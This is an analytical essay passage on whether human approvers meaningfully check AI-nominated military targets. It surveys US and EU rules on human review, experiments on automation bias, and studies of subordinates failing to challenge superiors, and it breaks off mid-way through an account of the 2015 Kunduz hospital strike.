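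The Pentagon has issued other guidance on autonomy since then. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines for creating the command, including one for nominating its commander by 7 January 2027. The article mentions no new version of Directive 3000.09. That is weak evidence that the 2023 text still stands, since the Pentagon could have replaced it as quietly as it revised the targeting doctrine.

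### Should "appropriate" stay undefined?

The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the American mission to the UN explained that the right level of judgement changes with the setting. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so if a rule required ten minutes of review, the missile would hit first. A staff planning to bomb a house next week has time for a much longer review, so no single minimum review time would suit both. Individual approvals are also arguably the wrong thing to count, because a commander who confines a weapon to one stretch of empty sea for an hour may exercise more judgement than an operator who clicks through a hundred alerts.

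Critics argue that the word "appropriate" in the US directive on autonomous weapons lets almost anything pass. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems these weapons raise. If an approver spends ten seconds reviewing a strike on a house that turns out to be full of children, nobody can show from the directive alone that ten seconds was too short.

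The defence is right about uniform numbers, but it doesn't justify having no numbers. Before a command uses a system, the Pentagon could require it to write down how long a review of each kind of target should take and what evidence the approver must see. Commands could keep those figures secret from the enemy and still show them to inspectors. The directive already takes this approach to testing, tying the amount of extra testing to how the system has changed.

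### International texts

The most direct international language about approvers is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes its provision that states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI well enough to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision covers competence, so a well-trained approver would satisfy it even with eight seconds to decide and a hostile commander.

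The provisional text of May 2025 from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". These measures could go beyond training to include redesigning the approver's screen or slowing the queue of targets. But the draft covers weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so it would largely not apply to a commander approving targets from a list compiled by software.

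The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by that year. In July, Just Security judged that the main goals had not been met, partly because states disagree about definitions. The convention works by consensus, so even the states most opposed to new limits had to accept whatever the conference adopted.

### How civilian law defines a sham review

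Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could try to avoid this rule by paying somebody to click "confirm", which the EU's data-protection regulators addressed in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

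In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. By analogy, a program that gives a man a high score for membership of an armed group has made the decision to target him if approvers nearly always follow the score. The analogy has no legal force in war, but it weakens the argument that software makes no decisions if it only gives recommendations.

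In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and maintained that two members of a specialist team had to agree on each case. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown it to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because the company had not established the reviewers' qualifications and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions. Uber had to prove that its review was real, but a person on a target list has no comparable procedure for demanding that proof from an army.

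Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret their output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires two reviewers with competence, training and authority, and nobody may act on a match until both have confirmed it. However, police, border and asylum authorities need not follow the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are the agencies most likely to arrest or turn away somebody because of a match. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and most other listed uses.

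The clearest protection for a reviewer who says no is in the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers workers such as delivery riders and drivers. It requires companies to employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions, and to give them the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. It also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

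| Text | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | System status and auditable data sources | No minimum | Certified training | Can end a supervised weapon's attack | None |
| Targeting doctrine (2026), as reported | AI may cross-check data | Aims for a faster tempo | Caution about over-reliance | Rests with the commander | None reported |
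| Political Declaration | Auditable methods and data | No minimum | Training against automation bias | Ability to switch systems off | None |
| GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | All relevant data | No minimum | Required | Power to change the decision | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | System's limits and how to read its output | No minimum | Required | Power to override or stop | None |
| Platform Work Directive | Regular evaluation of effects on workers | Enough staff for effective oversight | Required | Power to override | Yes |

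None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review. The GDPR guidelines come closest, because they require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which takes at least as long as reading the file. The Platform Work Directive addresses the problem through staffing, which an inspector can check by dividing the number of decisions by the hours reviewers worked.

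## Experiments on deference to a machine's recommendation

The Political Declaration and the EU's AI Act treat automation bias as a known hazard. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from experiments in which people receive advice the experimenter knows is wrong.

### Cockpits and cruise missiles

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether cockpit computers, installed to reduce human error, were creating new kinds of error. They published their best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail.

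Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button when a needle entered the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka's team told these students that the monitor could miss events or give bad instructions, but the gauges and the map were always right.

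Of the 100 events in a session, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at another part of the same screen.

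The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. But the monitor was right on 88 events by itself, so human supervision added less than one correct response on average. Supervisors caught between five and six of the monitor's twelve mistakes, but they also mishandled about five of the events it got right.

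As a group, the students followed the monitor even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who thought it less reliable made fewer errors.

Skitka's explanation is that people stop checking the gauges because each check takes a little attention and the monitor is usually right. They may also make less effort because they feel the machine shares the responsibility, just as people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Students who said the monitor had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They answered after the session, though, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

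In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, which may resemble conditions in a busy headquarters. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

Professional pilots also followed false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking approvers whether they would check a machine's claim is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

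Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied this problem in weapons control. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and needed to know how much the software should suggest. Sixty-four engineering students studied a printed table of missiles and targets and chose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each did this once with the computer's ranked recommendations and once without. For half of the students, the top recommendation was wrong because they had intelligence that the algorithm couldn't use.

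The recommendations made the students faster but no more accurate overall, and they made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. The students took about as long over a wrong recommendation as a right one, so the conflict with the intelligence they had doesn't seem to have made them stop and think. The evidence is thin, with one decision per student in each condition, but it was enough for Cummings and Guerlain to remove the recommendations from their next prototype. The software would still work out which missiles could reach the target, but the operator would choose among them unaided.

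### The West Point experiment

For two decades, few researchers tested military personnel. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

The participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to answer correctly, while in the five harder ones the image completely hid one of the three features.

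After answering, participants usually received advice that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the AI described as extensively tested was wrong about half the time.

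Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a participant could have checked the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice, when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
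| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |

The paper gives two pairs of rates for automation bias because it divides by different totals. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The 18.2 and 8.3 percent come from a regression on only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. The larger figures matter more for an approver, because they estimate how often a person who gets a bad recommendation accepts it.

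Even these figures understate how persuasive the advice was, because participants who had already misidentified the aircraft agreed with the wrong advice and had no answer to change. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, civilians who had first answered correctly switched after wrong advice about a third of the time, and cadets about a tenth. These are rough estimates, since the time limit probably made everyone less accurate than in practice.

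The civilians' practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart, and is told that a thoroughly tested system can, would be sensible to follow it. Some of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a reasonable response to lacking the skill. An army could reduce that part by teaching people to recognise aircraft, without mentioning AI.

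### Did everyone distrust good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that civilians and cadets showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than automation bias. Taken at face value, this would mean people are much more willing to ignore a machine than to obey it, which would ease worries about rubber-stamp approval.

The figure almost certainly includes people who agreed with the machine, because the study defines following the advice as switching one's answer to match it. A cadet who answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept hers would count as having rejected correct advice.

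The totals support this reading. The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 45 percent of all rounds. At that rate, they got advice in about 1,580 easier rounds, close to the 1,592 in the table. The total therefore seems to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. The advice was correct in about 800 of those rounds. If 718 of them were true rejections, civilians would have rejected correct advice nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who were guessing.

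The paper warns that its measure is a narrow proxy that cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. That warning does not cover cases where the participant and the AI agreed. Until someone recounts only the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, the study can't show that aversion was more common than bias, or that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it.

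### Why the cadets did better

The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less susceptible, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Although cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, the regression gives this explanation little support, because neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice in the combined sample. West Point might teach cadets to check advice, a habit the survey questions did not measure. The difference could also come from selection, since West Point chooses its students and the 45 percent of invited cadets who took part may have been more conscientious than the rest.

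The two groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is sound, but the experiment measures willingness to take an AI's advice, and three years of seeing chatbots make things up could have changed that for cadets and civilians alike. Surveying a new sample of civilians would settle the matter at fairly low cost.

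The description of the adviser did sway the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and given what the cadets knew, it was. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the label was no guide to accuracy. A cadet who relies on assurances about testing can be misled if they are wrong, and in a targeting cell they may come from the company that sold the software.

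The civilians came from an earlier and much larger survey with the same aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, questioned 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would be overconfident in it, and those who knew a lot would judge it about right. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice did rise with background in AI, from 20 percent among those with the least to a peak of 25 percent, and then fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

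That curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't by itself show who was biased. The appendix gives better evidence by looking at people who had done poorly during practice and whose change of answer affected whether they were right. About half of these changes were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Few people had that much background, though, and only 25 of about 9,000 got full marks on both quiz questions about AI.

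If the curve is right, the approvers most likely to defer too readily are officers who have taken only a short course. The effect was modest, however, and a human analyst described as thoroughly trained persuaded people slightly more often than an AI described in the same words.

### Simulated killing and real radiologists

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tried to give participants a task closer to deciding to kill somebody than identifying an aircraft is. They showed participants pictures of civilians and of the destruction left by drone strikes, and asked them to take the task seriously. Participants then saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. Before the final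 decision, a robot gave its opinion, which the experimenters had generated at random.

When a robot disagreed with them, people reversed their judgement in 58 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67 percent in an online experiment with 423. The robot's advice was uninformative, and following it lowered their accuracy from about 70 percent to about half, no better than guessing.

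These rates are far above the West Point ones, most likely because participants could not check the advice. The image had disappeared, so they had only their memory of a flash to weigh against a confident second opinion. In the easier West Point rounds, participants could compare the wing shapes with the guide. The contrast suggests that access to evidence matters a good deal to whether people resist bad advice, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. An approver who gets only a score and a name is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

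In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent.

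Experience helped, but the best group, which had only five members, still got more than half of those cases wrong. In one of Mosier's studies, however, experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss what the automation failed to announce.

The radiologists were probably influenced by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. Saving effort can't be the only reason, because they still had to look at each image.

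Anchoring also affects how to read the West Point results. The cadets committed to an answer before they heard the AI's, so they had their own answer to defend. An approver normally sees the machine's answer first, because the nomination is that answer. The cadets' 8.3 percent may therefore underestimate how often the same people would accept a bad nomination, even at the same task.

### Less time to decide

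If people follow machines partly to save effort, a deadline should make them follow more. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this at MIT with 16 people who matched missiles to missions on a computer. Participants had five minutes and could match by hand or ask the software for a plan. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, leaving 90 seconds to start again.

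Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would turn to the software, though with 16 people the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from slight to more than threefold. Performance didn't change significantly. The software's plans always met the basic requirements, so using it was often sensible, and the best score under pressure went to a participant who trusted the algorithm and altered only part of its plan. But some others said afterwards that they should have used the software and had been too flustered to think of it. Because the software was never wrong in the ways that mattered most, the experiment couldn't show what happens when it is.

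In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles where the answer that springs to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chat assistant that the experimenters had secretly set to give either right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, access to one that gave right answers raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and access to one that gave wrong answers lowered it by about 15. People also became more confident after using the assistant, even when it had misled them.

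The second experiment set a 30-second limit on some of the puzzles, which generally hurt performance. Correct advice from the assistant made up for part of the loss, and wrong advice still made people do worse. But wrong advice had also misled people who had no time limit, so giving approvers more time would not remove the harm unless they used that time to check the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's survey is consistent with the MIT study but doesn't isolate the effect of time. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds with AI advice. Those rounds cut the time from 10 seconds to 7 and hid a feature of the aircraft, and hiding it may have mattered more than the shorter time.

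These experiments support the view that haste increases reliance on software, but none compares a 20-second review of a target file with a half-hour one, so they don't show how many minutes a real review needs. A military could make that comparison by giving its own analysts old files whose outcomes it knows.

### When the machine is nearly always right

Laboratory machines make far more mistakes than an army would knowingly accept. Skitka's monitor failed on 12 of 100 events, Dratsch's suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 images, and the West Point adviser was wrong about half the time. Experimenters need enough errors to count, and a study with one error in a thousand cases would take too long, but people look for errors differently when errors are rare.

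In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard and two colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, a simplified version of screening luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report finding one.

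That study had no machine adviser, but a person reviewing nominations from good software has the same task of finding an occasional bad one among many sound ones. Reviews of automation research are consistent with the study, to the extent that they address the question. One by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

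Suppose that reviewers of targets missed errors at the rates Wolfe found. If 500 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, a reviewer would miss 7 percent of the errors and approve 35 wrongful strikes. If 10 were wrong, the reviewer would miss 30 percent and approve 3. More accurate software would therefore lead to fewer wrongful strikes, but each person wrongly nominated would be more likely to be approved as a target.

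Human reviewers are worst at noticing rare failures, which complicates the usual case for keeping an approver as insurance against the software's rare failures. The approver would still catch 70 percent of those errors, but a commander should not expect a reviewer who stopped most errors in a trial full of them to do as well when errors are rare. One remedy that follows directly from Wolfe's result is adding deliberate errors to the nominations, so that bad ones are less rare.

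### From a click to a strike

These experiments are well suited to showing cause. Skitka gave people the same events with and without an automated monitor, so the monitor must have caused the extra misses. Researchers can't run that comparison in a war. The effect has also appeared among students, pilots, radiologists and cadets, in tasks as different as solving puzzles and reading mammograms, so it is unlikely to come from one experiment's design.

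These experiments can't establish how often people in a targeting cell would defer to a machine. Nobody dies when a student clicks "enemy", and defenders of human approval can fairly argue that real stakes would make people more careful. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the radiologists who misgraded possible cancers weaken that argument only a little, because they also knew they were in an experiment.

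Other differences suggest that real approvers defer more than the experimental subjects did. Skitka's students worked for a little over an hour, while an approver may do the same job for months. An approver who rejects a nomination may also have a commander waiting for it, whereas the cadets who rejected the AI's advice faced no such pressure, because the experiments excluded it by design. On balance, the laboratory figures seem more likely to understate an approver's deference than to overstate it, but that is a judgement about which omissions matter more, and an experiment with a real military staff could overturn it.

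Every one of these tasks also had a correct answer, so none of them could measure whether a person would refuse the policy itself.

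## Experiments and crew records on challenging a superior

Unlike the West Point cadets, an approver who rejects a nomination usually has to tell a commander who wanted it.

The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing that makes a subordinate slow to challenge a superior. Subordinates may fear a penalty, or assume that the superior knows something they don't. Many do speak up, but so mildly that the superior can miss the warning. On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida jet began its take-off from Washington with ice blocking an engine sensor, so the instruments overstated the engines' thrust. "That don't seem right, does it?" the first officer asked. The captain said it was right, and the first officer answered that maybe it was. The jet crashed, killing 78 people.

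In the 1990s, the psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots how they would get a colleague to change course. Captains favoured commands, while first officers favoured hints. An approver hints in the same way when they comment "confidence a bit low?" and then click "approve".

### What changed obedience in Milgram's laboratory

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had volunteers give a man what they believed were electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks. The supposed shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in a laboratory coat told him to go on. Milgram then varied the setup.

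| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer presses the victim's hand onto the plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers", both accomplices, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 0 of 20 |
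| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer does a side task | 37 of 40 |

The last row is the most uncomfortable for a targeting staff, where nearly everybody does a side task. The two rows above it are more hopeful, because volunteers stopped readily when somebody else showed that stopping was possible or when those in charge openly disagreed. A commander who lets a lawyer and an intelligence officer argue in front of the approver may therefore make refusal easier than one who settles the argument beforehand and sends down a single recommendation.

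The telephone result needs careful interpretation because some volunteers told the absent experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they gave the lowest shock. They disobeyed without contradicting anyone. An approver whose software logs every click has few ways to disobey secretly.

Gina Perry and colleagues went through Milgram's archive and reported in 2020 that volunteers who believed the victim was really in pain were more likely to stop. Some of the obedience therefore came from people who suspected a trick, and the 65 percent obedience rate probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Dominic Packer compared eight versions of the experiment in 2008 and found that volunteers were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. The louder cries that came later had less effect. People seem to have stopped when they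 recognised that the man had a right to leave. Someone reviewing names on a target list does not hear the targets demand anything, so that prompt to stop is missing.

Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment up to 150 volts and reported in 2009 that 70 percent of volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that could be due to chance. But Burger's team found that nobody obeyed the experimenter's bluntest order, which told volunteers they had no choice and must go on. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher conclude that volunteers continued because they wanted to help with a scientific project they thought worthwhile, and that bare commands put them off. If they are right, approvers who believe in the campaign are the least likely to refuse, and a commander would not need to threaten them.

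### Two hospitals

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested obedience among nurses at work. A man calling himself a doctor, whom the nurse had never met, telephoned the ward and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Nurses who only read about the situation expected few to comply, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific methods.

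In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had noticed the overdose and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, while the others had never noticed it, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The interviews matter more than the count because both groups looked equally obedient from outside. A larger warning on the label might have helped the nurses who hadn't read it, but those who had read it and deferred needed a reason to think that they could be right and the doctor wrong.

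In a 1977 study, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tested whether nurses would obey an order to give an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well, when they could talk to colleagues. Two of the 18 nurses obeyed, according to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student notes on Get Revising. Simply Psychology suggests that knowing what an overdose would do gave the nurses an argument they could put to the doctor.

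Rank and Jacobson used a more familiar drug and also let the nurses consult colleagues, so their experiment can't show which change mattered more. Nurses may also have become less deferential in the eleven years since the earlier study. Still, an institution can make both of Rank and Jacobson's changes. An approver who gets an unfamiliar score for an unfamiliar building, with nobody to ask, is in the position of the nurses in the earlier study. Knowing the district and being able to ask the analyst at the next desk whether the warehouse looks odd would put the approver in the position of Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

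Milgram's volunteers disobeyed more often when orders came by telephone, but distance may not make refusal easier if the superior will soon learn of it. Hofling's doctor also gave his order by telephone, and all but one nurse obeyed. Milgram's volunteers could disobey in private, whereas the nurses expected the doctor to reach the ward within minutes and see whether they had given the drug. Similarly, an approver's commander may be in another country and still see the list of refusals the same evening.

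### First officers who kept quiet

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 waited in fog on the runway at Tenerife. Its captain, Jacob van Zanten, was the airline's senior instructor on the type and had tested the first officer on it about two months before. When the captain began to open the throttles, the first officer pointed out that they had no clearance yet, and the captain told him to ask for it. The tower gave them a route to fly but not permission to take off. The captain released the brakes while the first officer was still reading the route back, and this time the first officer did not object. A few seconds later the flight engineer asked whether the Pan American jet was off the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was, and nobody asked again. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

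Tenerife is the standard example of an authority gradient, but rank was only part of the cause. Two radio messages that might have stopped the take-off blocked each other, and the tower's wording was ambiguous. The first officer had also successfully challenged the captain less than a minute before, which may have made it harder to challenge him again.

NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the US safety board had blamed the crew's actions at least in part. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. First officers made 54 of these 70 failures, which occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

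Crew members also challenged bad tactical decisions less often than procedural slips. The board recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of 51 bad decisions but only 11 of 73 slips. The most common bad decision was a failure to act, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. According to the board, nobody can argue about a switch in the wrong position, but questioning a decision may look like an attack on the captain's authority. When the captain fails to act, there is also no obvious moment to speak, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain will correct the error.

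An approver can expect the same difference between saying "This photograph is from 2019", which resembles the switch example, and saying "I don't think this man matters enough to justify hitting his house", which questions the commander's judgement.

The board could not tell whether a silent first officer had noticed the error, so some of the 54 failures may have had nothing to do with deference. It also studied only accidents, which leaves out most cases where a first officer spoke up and the captain corrected the error. The review shows that first officers often failed to challenge errors before crashes, but not how often they fail to do so in general.

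In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the board had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together. Nobody can say whether this raised the risk without knowing how often it happens on safe flights, but a headquarters that rotates approvers through short shifts should probably find out whether new pairings are riskier.

### Teaching people to object

Airlines responded with crew resource management, training in which pilots practise sharing information and questioning one another. The NTSB review describes a full programme as classroom teaching, simulator practice with feedback, and continued reinforcement on the job. It also repeats a Federal Aviation Administration warning that attitudes tend to revert if the training is not renewed.

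Many airlines also adopted the two-challenge rule. A pilot who questions what the other is doing and gets no adequate response must ask again, then take control if the second challenge also fails. The rule was first meant to protect against a captain who had fallen ill without anyone realising. It also helps a timid first officer, because the second challenge becomes a duty and the captain has less reason to take it as an insult. Hospitals borrowed the rule, but there a junior who fails twice usually goes to someone more senior instead of taking over the procedure.

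The rule might not have saved the aircraft at Tenerife. Two people there each raised a different point, and each got a confident reply. The rule counts only unanswered questions, so it doesn't protect against a wrong answer.

Training improves how crews behave, but its effect on safety is uncertain. Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in 2008 and found large improvements in crews' attitudes and behaviour, with smaller gains in knowledge. They had too little data to tell whether training reduced crashes, partly because crashes are rare. GAO reviewed 169 accidents involving major American airlines from 1983 to 1995 and judged that crews had misapplied the training's principles in about 15. One was the 1994 crash at Charlotte, which killed 37 people. The captain gave a wrong order during a sudden wind shift, and the first officer did not question it.

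Medical researchers can stage a superior's mistake instead of relying on records of past accidents, as studies of airline crews often do. In a 2014 trial led by Maria Barzallo Salazar, 55 medical students each assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to ask questions beforehand and discouraged others, then deliberately made a mistake. Eighty-two percent of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30 percent of the others. The students had the same training and saw the same error, so the difference came from how the surgeon treated them for a few minutes.

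Training subordinates to speak up has worked less well. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to trainee anaesthetists in a simulator and found that they challenged senior doctors better in the next scenario. But the trainees were retested the same day, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. A randomised trial of 71 practising anaesthetists, published by Daniel Raemer and colleagues in 2016, found no difference between those who had attended a workshop on speaking up and those who hadn't. Participants said they had held back because they were uncertain about the problem, respected the other person's experience and expected repercussions. A set form of words and an available second opinion were among the things that helped.

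An army that wants its approvers to object should therefore probably start with the commanders. Training junior staff is easier to arrange, but it doesn't change the commanders.

### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. No software had nominated the building as a target, but the case is useful because recorders preserved what the crew said to one another and to people on the ground. United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) sets out the exchanges. Three generals from outside Afghanistan ran the inquiry, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, according to CENTCOM.

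Afghan troops planned to clear an intelligence compound that they believed the Taliban held, and an American ground commander nearby directed the supporting gunship by radio through a controller. The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or a map of protected sites, and its data link then failed. When the controller passed on the compound's coordinates, the gunship was circling wide to avoid a missile threat, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates seemed to fall in an empty field. The crew looked nearby for a more likely target and settled on a large compound 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

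They then asked a good many questions.

| What the crew asked | What the controller answered | What lay behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the large compound the objective? | Yes, within about 15 seconds | Neither he nor the ground commander could see it |
| What does the objective look like? | A walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side | A description from Afghan forces that would fit much of the city |
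| What does "soften the target" mean? | Destroy any targets that might impede the partner force | The ground commander had no authority for such fire |
| Which rules allow the strike? | Self-defence | The Afghan convoy was about 9 kilometres from its objective and not under fire |
| Is it the T-shaped building? | Yes | The Afghan description again |

The crew did not tell the ground about doubts that might have stopped the strike. Once the gunship moved overhead, the operator of its television camera entered the coordinates again, and this time they led to a different compound, which was the real objective. He said he wanted the crew to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anybody hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller about the earlier reading, which had led to a field, but never mentioned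 the new one. No one told the ground that the people in the compound carried no visible weapons. The operator complained to the crew that the controller was being "very vague". The fire control officer said "I don't want to tell you how to do your job but" and did not finish the sentence.

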